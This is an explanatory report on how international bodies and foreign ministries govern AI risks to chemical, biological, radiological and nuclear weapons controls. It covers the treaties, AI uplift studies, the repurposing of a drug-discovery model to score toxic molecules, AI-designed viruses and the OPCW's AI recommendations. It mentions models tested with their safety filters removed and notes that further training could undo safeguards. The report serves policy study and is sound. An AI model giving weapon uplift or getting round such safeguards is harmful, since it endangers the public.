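# How international organisations and foreign ministries govern AI risks in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

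## Which treaties and bodies control weapons of mass destruction, and where does AI come in?

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and, in most official usage, radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Officials often call these four classes, and the materials used in them, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The core rules on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons come from three treaties negotiated between the 1960s and the 1990s, each with its own members, meeting places and way of taking decisions. None of them mentions artificial intelligence (AI), which refers to computer systems that perform tasks such as prediction, writing and design, today mostly by learning from data.

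AI may help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. Nuclear-armed states may also build it into the systems that warn of an attack and advise leaders on how to respond, and inspectors may use it to check whether states keep their treaty commitments. Different bodies deal with these uses because the treaties differ in what they ban and whom they allow to inspect.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans its states parties (the states that have joined it) from developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons. It had 193 states parties when their yearly conference opened on 23 November 2026, according to *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency TASS. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the treaty. Its members meet at the conference, elect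 a smaller Executive Council, and pay for a Technical Secretariat, which employs the inspectors who check compliance.

Checks under the Convention start with states' declarations about chemicals on three lists, known as schedules. *Fundamental Provisions*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, explains that negotiators chose the entries for their toxicity, history of use in war and commercial value. Schedule 1 holds chemicals with very few peaceful uses, such as nerve agents, and Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry often makes in large quantities. Every year each state declares what its companies and laboratories did with listed chemicals and what they expect to do in the next year. Inspectors then visit some of the declared sites to check that the declarations are accurate.

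The British Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records that one organisation in Britain declared work with Schedule 1 chemicals in 2025, nine with Schedule 2 chemicals and none with Schedule 3 chemicals. Sixty-six declared large-scale production of organic chemicals that appear on no schedule, because the Convention also opens plants that make these chemicals to inspection once their output passes a threshold. Three of the five inspections in Britain that year were at such plants, and the other two were at the defence laboratory at Porton Down.

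In October 2025 the then Director-General of the OPCW told its Executive Council that the Secretariat cannot start an investigation on its own, even where an allegation of chemical weapons use is credible (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025). A state has to act first. Any state party may demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice, but none did so in the Convention's first 25 years.

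States parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can outvote an objector. They first seek consensus, which any one state can block. If that fails, the chair defers the matter for 24 hours and tries again, after which two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, according to the OPCW's account of the conference. In April 2021 they voted to suspend some of Syria's rights; the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomed the return of those rights in October 2026. Wang Daxue, a senior official in China's foreign ministry, complained in November 2025 that states increasingly call a vote by default, China Daily (2025) reported.

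A lack of money also limits the organisation. Members had left about 20 million euros unpaid in 2026, roughly a quarter of the budget. Sabrina Dallafior, the new Director-General, asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026).

### The general purpose criterion

The schedules set out what states must declare, but Article II of the Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical, or precursor for making one, is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Diplomats call this the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare.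 Without the condition about quantity, a government could claim that any stockpile was for research.

Article II also applies to toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production", so it makes no legal difference whether a chemist or a computer program came up with the molecule. *What is a chemical weapon?*, on the arms control blog The Trench, explains that the negotiators wanted to cover chemicals nobody had yet developed. *The fast and the deadly* (2024), a European Leadership Network commentary for a German foreign ministry conference, applies the same reasoning to AI and says the ban holds whether or not AI is involved.

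The criterion applies even to common substances such as chlorine. Industry uses chlorine all over the world and no schedule lists it, but the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* notes that attackers have used it as a chemical weapon. The Novichok nerve agents show the delay in updating the schedules. Britain holds Russian operatives responsible for an attack with one of these agents on British soil in 2018. No schedule listed the agent at the time, but it met the definition in Article II of the Convention, so the ban on using chemical weapons in Article I already covered the attack. The states parties added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 only in November 2019, and the specific duties that come with listing followed later.

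A poison designed by an AI system would start in the same position. Developing it as a weapon would breach the ban from the first day, but it would not be on any schedule, so states would have no routine duty to report it as a listed chemical. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written by a group of scientific advisers, acknowledges that the schedules may not explicitly capture future threats. Inspections of plants that make unlisted organic chemicals narrow this gap a little, but they concentrate on large-scale industry. The legal ban needs no amendment for AI, but it is less certain that anyone would notice a breach.

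### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) entered into force in 1975. It bans the development, production, acquisition, transfer, stockpiling and use of biological and toxin weapons, according to a 2024 background document by the BWC Implementation Support Unit. Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, bringing the membership to 189 (CBW Events, 2025). Under its own general purpose criterion, the treaty bans germs and toxins of any origin, in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no schedules, so a newly designed virus can fall under the ban without being listed.

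The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol to strengthen it stopped in 2001, and biology has no equivalent of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). States parties exchange information about their laboratories and outbreaks each year as a confidence-building measure, but nobody verifies it. A small Implementation Support Unit in the UN disarmament office in Geneva services the treaty's meetings. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an introductory booklet with figures as of September 2024, puts the treaty's annual budget at just over 2.1 million US dollars. The dues that OPCW members failed to pay in 2026 total roughly ten times that amount.

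A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. If it believes that someone has used a biological or chemical weapon, it can also ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate. The Secretary-General has no permanent inspectors for this and relies on experts whom governments nominate in advance. *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026), a newsletter of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, counted 649 qualified experts on the roster in July 2026. This arrangement covers alleged use and gives nobody the right to visit laboratories routinely while a weapon is still in development.

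BWC members make decisions by consensus, so a single objection can hold up a whole package of measures. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of reports, the observer Richard Guthrie writes that most delegations broadly supported a draft package to strengthen the treaty, but Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. Consensus does give every state a reason to keep taking part, and no member can later complain that others imposed the result. Guthrie gives the treaty a major part of the credit for biological weapons spreading less widely than many commentators feared, and he disagrees with the common view that it is simply weak.

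### Nuclear and radiological weapons

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), which promise to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith. All other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A newer treaty, in force since 2021, bans nuclear weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

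The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks compliance through agreements called safeguards. Under these agreements, a state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and where it is kept. Inspectors measure the material, compare their measurements with the state's records, and use seals and cameras to detect whether someone has moved the material. An additional protocol, which many states have accepted, gives the agency more information and wider access. The agency's 35-member Board of Governors can decide by vote and report a breach to the Security Council.

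Safeguards work because a nuclear weapon needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can count. Safeguards do not track knowledge, so an AI system that explains nuclear engineering falls outside them unless its advice leads to activity with material or equipment. They also give the agency no general right to examine the nuclear-weapon states' arsenals or the computers that control them. The NPT has no standing organisation. Its members steer it through review conferences, which usually meet every five years and decide by consensus, so Russia alone was able to block the final document in 2022.

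Radiological weapons have no treaty of their own. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed elements of one in 1979, but negotiations in Geneva never produced an agreement. A 2005 convention against nuclear terrorism requires its members to criminalise the use of radioactive material to kill or injure people, and Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. States control the radioactive sources used in hospitals and factories mainly through national regulation and non-binding IAEA guidance.

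### Where the AI problems fall

Weapon-making is the problem that spreads over the most forums. If a member of an armed group uses an AI system to help make a weapon, the CWC applies if the result is a toxic chemical, and the BWC, which has no inspectorate, applies if it is a virus. Toxins, which are poisons produced by living organisms, come under both treaties, according to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*. The treaties bind states and rely on them to write the bans into domestic law, so it is up to national police, courts and regulators, rather than an international body, to arrest the person or order the AI company to change its product.

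AI poses a different kind of danger in nuclear decision-making. For example, an early-warning system that uses AI to sort satellite data could wrongly report an incoming missile. The IAEA would have nothing to inspect, because nobody would have made a new weapon and no material would have gone missing. A 2024 European Leadership Network commentary argued that all nuclear-weapon states had begun to bring AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that warn of attack, advise leaders and carry their orders. It described a consensus among those states that a human must stay involved before any launch, but warned that they may understand human control differently. No treaty governs the use of AI in nuclear decision-making, so the task falls to the nuclear-armed states themselves and to the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions are only recommendations.

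Using AI for inspection mostly concerns organisations that have inspectors. The OPCW's scientific advisers recommended a system that would turn declarations into searchable data, translate them and pull out the relevant entries, with an expert reviewing every record. The OPCW can build this system if its members pay for it. Using the same software for the BWC would first raise the question of who may verify what a state declares, since no one has that authority.

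| Treaty | Body | Decision rule | Powers | AI problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWC | OPCW, The Hague | Consensus first, then a two-thirds vote | Receives declarations, inspects sites, investigates alleged use; can suspend a state's rights | Weapon-making; inspection tools |
| BWC | Meetings of states parties and a support unit, Geneva | Consensus | No inspections; states may complain to the Security Council | Weapon-making |
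| NPT | Review conferences; IAEA, Vienna | Consensus at review conferences; votes on the IAEA Board | IAEA checks nuclear material and reports breaches | Weapon-making; inspection tools |
| No treaty on radiological weapons | National regulators; IAEA guidance | None in common | National law | Weapon-making |
| No treaty on AI in nuclear command | Nuclear-armed states; UN General Assembly | Each state's own choice; Assembly votes | Pledges and recommendations | Nuclear decision-making |

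### Who speaks for a state

The members of all these forums are governments, and foreign ministries normally speak for them. The ministry's arms control department, staffed by diplomats, lawyers and some technical advisers, drafts the national position and clears it with other ministries. A permanent mission, an embassy to an international organisation, then presents the position and negotiates on instructions from the capital. The mission in Geneva covers the BWC, the one in The Hague the OPCW, the one in Vienna the IAEA, and the one in New York the General Assembly and the Security Council.

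States staff this work differently. Wang, who led China's delegation to the OPCW conference in 2025, is deputy director-general of his ministry's arms control department. Oman's ambassador to the Netherlands is also its representative to the OPCW, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Oman in joint statement on chemical weapons* (2025). In Britain, the office that collects chemical declarations from about 350 organisations a year is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. That department and the foreign office published the *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* in November 2026, which named AI as an opportunity for verification and a possible change to the threat.

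The officials who know AI systems best usually work outside foreign ministries. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, belongs to the science and technology department, and its American counterpart belongs to the Department of Commerce. Both deal directly with AI companies, but neither has its own seat at the OPCW or the BWC, so their experts take part if the government includes them in its delegation. The diplomats who represent governments there often lack the technical knowledge. In *Revolution or Evolution?* (2025), the non-proliferation researchers Bajema and Zarka write that diplomats and policymakers "do not know enough" about how AI might open new routes to these weapons.

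The United Nations similarly separates general AI assessment from disarmament. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) comes from a body that assesses AI in general and is separate from the disarmament meetings. Linking the two takes staff, and many states have few to spare. When the chair of the BWC talks split the negotiations into parallel groups in August 2026, some smaller delegations told CBW Events that they could not follow everything. Several had only one person available most of the time.

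## Does AI make these weapons easier to obtain?

Delegates negotiating over AI and these weapons first need to know how much AI has changed the threat. Researchers call this change uplift, meaning the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI system compared with other available help, such as a search engine or a textbook. The comparison matters because much of the science behind older weapons is already public, and a chatbot that only repeats it gives almost no uplift, though its answers may alarm readers.

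General-purpose chatbots, which run on large language models, can explain a procedure to a beginner. Specialised design tools propose new molecules, proteins or genomes, and mostly help people who already know what to do with the results. Most public experiments with either kind of system concern chemistry and biology.

### The drug-discovery experiment

Since 2014 Switzerland has run Spiez CONVERGENCE, a conference series on how advances in chemistry and biology affect the two conventions. The organisers are the university ETH Zurich and a federal laboratory in Spiez that works on protection against these weapons. The Swiss foreign and defence ministries support the series, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022), which also names the organisers. For the 2021 meeting they asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals,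 an American company that uses AI to search for new drugs, to talk about how someone might misuse its software.

The company's program generates molecules and scores them, and predicted toxicity normally lowers the score. To prepare the talk, the staff reversed this so that predicted toxicity raised the score. An ordinary 2015 computer produced 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The list included known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some of which the program rated as more toxic than an existing nerve agent. The researchers published an account in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 and briefed the White House science office.

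The experiment showed that a company could cheaply turn a routine design tool to harmful use with public data. Nobody made any of the molecules. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) calls them "highly toxic", but the program only predicted this. The researchers chose to stop before narrowing down the list, so it is still unknown how many of the new molecules would be as poisonous as predicted, or whether anyone could produce and store them.

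Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes repeatedly failed to turn theoretical possibilities into working weapons. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that such a quick supply of candidates could still speed up the work. Brackmann and colleagues pointed out that an attacker would find it easier to make an old agent, whose production methods are known, than to work out how to make a new one. One of them, Cédric Invernizzi, had also co-written the 2022 account that helped to raise the alarm. He and his co-authors warned in that account that many companies make molecules to order, and that few if any checks would stop them from making a new poison for a customer.

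### A laboratory trial with beginners

By early 2025 AI systems were beating biologists in written tests. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Nobody knew whether a beginner could turn such answers into successful laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, from late June to late August 2025. Of these, 77 chosen at random had the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters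 that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The five tasks imitated the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but the gap was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group.

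Because so few people finished, the researchers added an unplanned analysis that pooled results from all the tasks. They estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a moderate drop in the success rate to well over a doubling.

The participants' conversations with the chatbots help explain the mixed results. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for routine procedures but often made mistakes when a task required exact genetic sequences and matching materials. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner but was no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to trust it somewhat less, while people without it became more convinced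 that it would have helped them.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, reports a separate experiment in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners with only the internet. So AI can improve a person's answers much more than their laboratory work.

### What the trial leaves open

The trial was too small to show whether AI gives beginners a moderate advantage. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The pooled estimate makes a very large effect unlikely for that summer's models, but is consistent with a smaller one.

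The trial provides weaker evidence about later models. Participants could use GPT-5 only from 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and developers have since released more capable models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because people may get better at using AI, and because specialised biology tools already make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. However, the trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project.

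The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board, although the researchers state that funders had no authority over the design. The co-author who wrote for METR argues that such trials take too long to guide decisions about releasing a model, and that researchers should also measure how much AI helps experts.

Even a clear laboratory result would not translate directly into a risk of attack. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey in which forecasters imagined that a repeat of the trial had found fivefold uplift. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, which suggests that they expected other obstacles to remain.

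### Viruses designed by an AI model

In August 2026, the journal *Science* published the first complete virus genomes designed by AI, the work of King and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. The viruses are bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria, and doctors hope to use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

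The team used Evo, a model that learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Zimmer (2026) reports in *The New York Times* that the researchers trained it further on a well-studied bacteriophage and about 15,000 of its relatives. Evo then generated about 700,000 candidate genomes. The team made DNA for 285 of the most promising and tested it in bacteria. Sixteen produced working viruses. Some multiplied faster than the natural virus, and mixtures of the new viruses killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus's relatives.

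The researchers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, along with similar viruses of animals, plants and fungi. In a commentary in *Science*, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University, praised this but doubted it would be enough. They wrote that further training could partly undo the safeguard, and nobody yet knows how easily, according to Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*. They concluded that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI now exists but "the governance to safely steer it does not". CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* reports that they also argued nobody should use such data to generate genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals or plants.

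Hanke gave Zimmer an example of the gap. A new US National Institutes of Health policy bars experiments that would make biological agents more harmful, but it prohibits work done purely on a computer only if it involves an "entity of concern". Officials can recognise smallpox as one, but they have no agreed way to judge whether a virus that has never existed qualifies.

The experiment is strong evidence that AI can help specialists design a small virus. It is not evidence about beginners, since the team included some of the leading researchers in the field. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* adds that the experiment does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist in Barcelona, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI designs functional bacteriophages from scratch* that he considers the risk lower than with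 chatbots, because few designs work and someone has to test each one in a laboratory. Víctor de Lorenzo, another scientist quoted there, worried more about what would follow if researchers extended the method to viruses that infect human cells. It is unclear how soon that might happen, and one expert, Berke, told Scientific American that "we don't have a great sense" of how fast the capability is growing.

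### What developers find when they test their own models

Several AI companies have published safety policies that set thresholds for dangerous abilities. A typical threshold is the ability to give a beginner meaningful help in making a biological weapon. The companies test new models before release and add stronger safeguards if a model may have crossed a threshold.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research by independent experts, major developers have released some recent models with extra safeguards because their tests could no longer rule out that the models could help a beginner make a weapon. Anthropic took this precaution with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so with ChatGPT Agent that July. Neither company had proved that its model could provide such help.

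These are self-assessments. The company sets the threshold, judges the results and profits from the product, so it has a reason to play down dangers that would delay its release. It may also gain from making its model sound powerful. Outsiders find the results hard to check, partly because developers and governments keep important evidence secret to prevent misuse, as the *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) explains.

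The added safeguards, which include filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, work only while the company runs the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most biological AI tools are open-weight, which means anyone can download them and run them on their own computer.

### Material, equipment and skill

An attacker needs more than advice, and how much advice helps depends on the weapon. The main barrier to a nuclear weapon is the material, because producing weapon-grade uranium or plutonium takes large industrial facilities and normally the resources of a state. AI could help a state's engineers with calculations, but it cannot supply an armed group with the material.

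Radioactive sources are much more common, and someone who has stolen a strong one has already overcome the main obstacle to a radiological weapon. Better advice from AI changes little, and security at the places that hold the sources matters more.

The barriers to chemical weapons are more evenly spread. Information about older agents is partly public, but a group still has to obtain ingredients that many governments control, and produce and release a poison without killing its own members. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained chemists and its own production plant when it attacked the Tokyo underground with a nerve agent in 1995. An AI system might replace some of the expertise such a group has to recruit, but not the ingredients or the plant.

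Skill probably matters most for biological weapons. Germs multiply, so a small sample can be enough, and much of the equipment is standard in research laboratories. Aum Shinrikyo also tried to make biological weapons, but its attempts caused no known casualties. Trained people can do far more. Brackmann and colleagues report that Swiss researchers had a reconstructed COVID-19 virus in their laboratory 33 days after its genetic sequence became public. If AI could pass on such skill, it would remove a barrier that treaties and export controls do little to maintain.

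Experts have trouble judging which skills are hard to learn. Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to struggle to grow cells without a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group succeeded, and other tasks were much harder than planned. Automation may also reduce the need for skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an October update, describes cloud laboratories, which run automated experiments for remote customers, but adds that humans remain essential to operating them.

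### Where experts disagree

The October 2025 update called the evidence on biological weapons "limited and contested". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, states that AI systems can provide detailed information relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and match or beat experts in many written tests. However, it finds "substantial uncertainty" about how much they raise the overall risk.

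Much of the disagreement is about which evidence should count. People who worry most point to the test scores and the speed of progress, and expect laboratory results to follow. Sceptics put more weight on the history of weapons programmes and on trials in real laboratories. The two sides also disagree about who the likely attacker is. The 2025 trial is fairly reassuring about the models of that time if the attacker is a beginner, but it is barely relevant if the attacker is a trained scientist with access to a laboratory, in which case the bacteriophage experiment matters more.

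Governments also have to decide how much proof they need before acting. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Scientific American in 2022 that regulating drug-discovery software could be premature until someone showed that it could readily help develop a weapon. Inglesby and Hanke want oversight of AI-designed genomes now, before anyone has used the method to make a virus that infects people. The most direct proof would be an attempt to make a weapon with AI, but nobody can run that test safely, and in many cases it would be illegal.

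## What has the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons done about AI?

The OPCW began following AI years before anyone showed that the technology might help design a poison. Since 2024 it has held an international conference, arranged a research competition and published a 120-page report with 16 recommendations. None of this has changed what states must declare or what inspectors may examine. Most of the recommendations depend on funding or on the cooperation of governments and companies.

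### How AI reached the agenda

The organisation's Scientific Advisory Board is a panel of experts who advise the Director-General on scientific developments. A working group of the board wrote the March 2026 OPCW report on AI, which includes a history of the board's interest in the subject. In 2012 the board noted that scientists were sharing ever larger databases of chemicals. AI came up at a workshop in Brazil in 2017, and the board devoted a section of its report for the 2018 review conference to AI and big data. In June 2022, three months after the drug-discovery researchers published their account, the board held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry.

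For the 2023 review conference, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board advised the organisation to watch AI-assisted chemistry closely and to consider the opportunities as well as the risks. In the *Response to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2023), then Director-General Fernando Arias called the spread of AI particularly striking.

Arias made AI a priority in 2024. In April he invited ten outside specialists to explain what current systems could do. IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture took part, according to a statement by the AiXist Consortium (2025), a civil society group concerned with AI and existential risks. Arias spoke at a German conference on AI and weapons of mass destruction in June, and in July he told the Executive Council that he would set up a working group. The advisory board had recommended one, according to the OPCW (2025) record of its next session.

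From 22 to 24 October 2024, Morocco and the OPCW held a conference in Rabat on how AI could help carry out the Convention. The 190 participants came from governments, international organisations, universities, campaign groups and the chemical industry. They represented 46 states parties, a little under a quarter of the membership, from all five of the OPCW's regional groups. According to an OPCW (2025) note, participants discussed risks but also stressed that every region should benefit from AI and that developing countries should be able to use it to meet their obligations. The Rabat conference and the April meeting also showed that some members have advanced AI and the data systems to support it, while others lack specialists and even basic rules for protecting sensitive data.

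The OPCW also launched an AI Research Challenge, funded by the European Union and Britain. It asked researchers to propose AI tools that would strengthen the organisation's capabilities, according to *What are the initiatives of OPCW*, a page on a website about The Hague. The chosen teams worked through 2025. One of them, at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, set out to train software to recognise the chemical signatures that help investigators compare samples of chemical weapons. When the working group finished its report, it still said the results would be useful later.

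### Who wrote the report

The temporary working group's mandate ran from 1 January to 31 December 2025. Its 15 members represented 14 states parties and came from universities, companies, the armed forces and the advisory board. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of Accenture chaired it, with the Moroccan computer scientist Hajar Mousannif as vice-chair. After an online introduction, the group met in The Hague from 9 to 11 April, according to OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025). OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025) gives 24 to 26 June as the dates of the next meeting, which took place in Shanghai at an AI centre that China runs for the BRICS group of emerging economies. The group returned to the Netherlands in September.

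The European Union and the United States paid for the group's work, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting, so the group had support from governments that compete over AI. Members had to reach consensus on every recommendation, which makes it harder to dismiss the result as one country's view. The need for consensus may also have favoured recommendations that nobody had strong reasons to oppose.

Several of the group's members and speakers worked for companies with a stake in the subject. One member came from Google DeepMind and another from Chemical.AI, which sells software for planning how to make chemicals. The group needed people with inside knowledge of these products, but it was also deciding how much oversight they should have. It settled on voluntary contact with the companies that sell them.

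The group used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, to combine members' contributions into draft text for the report, which human experts reviewed.

### What the four subgroups found

The first subgroup looked at how AI helps people plan and carry out chemical reactions. Chemists often plan by retrosynthesis, working backwards from the molecule they want to simpler ingredients. Software trained on large collections of past reactions can now propose whole routes of this kind. Making a highly toxic chemical used to require long experience with reactions that fail or behave differently on a larger scale. The subgroup concluded that AI can replace part of this experience and shorten the search for a workable route.

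The group based that conclusion on published research and expert presentations. It ran no trial like the one in which beginners tried laboratory biology, so it could not say how much such software would help someone in practice. Even with a good plan, a person would still have to obtain the ingredients and do the work.

Automated laboratories might eventually take over some of that work. The group looked at cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, and self-driving laboratories, whose software also chooses the next experiment based on the last result. It cites a study by the American research organisation RAND that identified 15 organisations running cloud laboratories. Customers of cloud laboratories do not need to buy chemicals or equipment themselves, so an authority that watches for suspicious purchases would see only part of what they do. Automated laboratories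 are now most common in advanced research, and the group expects them to spread.

The second subgroup studied data, mainly the declarations that states send to the OPCW. About 90 states submit them, in any of six official languages. Nearly a third of these states use non-standard formats, including printed and handwritten pages, which staff have to type in. Declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. All this makes it hard for the Secretariat to search its almost three decades of information about the chemical industry for trends or contradictions.

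The third subgroup worked on detection. Instruments identify a chemical by its spectrum, a characteristic pattern of signals, which software compares with a library of known spectra. A new poison would not be in the library. AI can predict a molecule's spectrum before anyone has made the molecule, so the OPCW could add suspected threats in advance. Predicted spectra would already help with the nerve agents added to Schedule 1 in 2020, about which little information is public.

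AI can also predict how toxic a chemical is. In one study that the group cites, software averaged 87% accuracy across nine kinds of toxicity test, covering 190,000 chemicals. Repeated animal tests gave the same result only 81% of the time. The software may still predict poorly for molecules unlike those it was trained on, and the group wants specialised laboratories to check any tool before the OPCW relies on it. Someone could also misuse such software, as the drug-discovery experiment showed.

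The fourth subgroup examined training inspectors with virtual reality headsets. Inspectors could practise in a simulated chemical plant or attack scene and repeat the exercise as often as they liked. The University of Vienna and an Italian foundation have developed virtual characters that react to a trainee's tone, so a witness who is questioned aggressively may give wrong answers. Headsets cannot yet reproduce the heat, heavy equipment and real danger of a mission, so the group insists that inspectors keep training with actual chemical agents.

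### The sixteen recommendations

The group arranged its recommendations under five headings. It did not estimate their cost, but the recommendations show what the OPCW would need.

| Head | Recommendations | Main proposals | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued monitoring | 1–2 | Regular reviews of AI and automated laboratories | Staff time and outside experts |
| Outreach and engagement | 3–6 | Contact with AI bodies, software vendors and journals; a list of signs of misuse | Willing companies; experts from states |
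| Verification | 7–9 | An AI system for declarations; a review of inspection practices; better tools for identifying chemicals | Money; states' trust in how the OPCW handles their data |
| Readiness and training | 10–14 | AI specialists, simulations, a secure chatbot and a study of possible new threats | Money and permanent posts |
| Capacity building | 15–16 | Training for states; pairing of advanced and less advanced states | Donors and volunteers |

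Half of the recommendations, numbers 7 to 14, are about the OPCW's own tools, staff and preparation. The group could give detailed advice on these because the Secretariat has much more control over its own computers than over the people who might misuse AI.

### How a declaration would pass through the system

The most detailed proposal is the system for processing declarations. The group modelled it on the work of the IAEA, whose safeguards department has begun using AI to read reports in many formats.

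Suppose a state sends a declaration in Spanish, partly typed and partly handwritten, reporting that a company exported 12 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical to a neighbouring country. Staff log and scan the document. They keep the original unchanged, including any mistakes, because it is the state's legal statement.

The software then turns the scan into text and translates it into English. Someone professionally fluent in both languages checks the translation. This is difficult because one compound can have different names in different languages.

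Next, the software copies the chemical's name, the amount and the trading partner into a table. Suppose it misreads the handwritten 12 as 72. An expert compares the table with the original, corrects the figure and approves the record. If the state itself had written 72 by mistake, the expert would leave that figure in the record and raise the question separately, because the record must show what the state declared.

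The approved record goes into a secure database, along with a log of who checked, changed or opened it. The software can now compare the record with other declarations. If the neighbour reported importing only 7 tonnes, the software flags the 5-tonne gap, but it never determines that a state has broken the rules. An expert decides whether the likely cause is a typing error, a shipment sent in one year and received in the next, or a problem that the Secretariat should raise with the two governments.

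All of this would run on computers not connected to outside networks, so that confidential information does not reach an AI company. The group advises the OPCW to start with a few declarations, set a limit on acceptable errors and expand the system only if it performs well. The group also wants the OPCW to tell states how it uses AI on their data.

Human approval protects against errors only if reviewers check the records carefully. A person who has approved hundreds of correct records may stop looking closely at the next one. The group recognises the danger of relying too much on AI. It recommends teaching staff to recognise typical errors and giving five to ten experts advanced training in overseeing these systems.

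The system would give staff more time for analysis and help them notice contradictions between declarations. It would be much less useful against a secret laboratory, since a government or armed group that makes a chemical weapon will not declare it. The group also suggests using AI to study satellite images and other public information, but its main examples concern the planning and safety of missions the OPCW is already sending.

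### Signs of misuse

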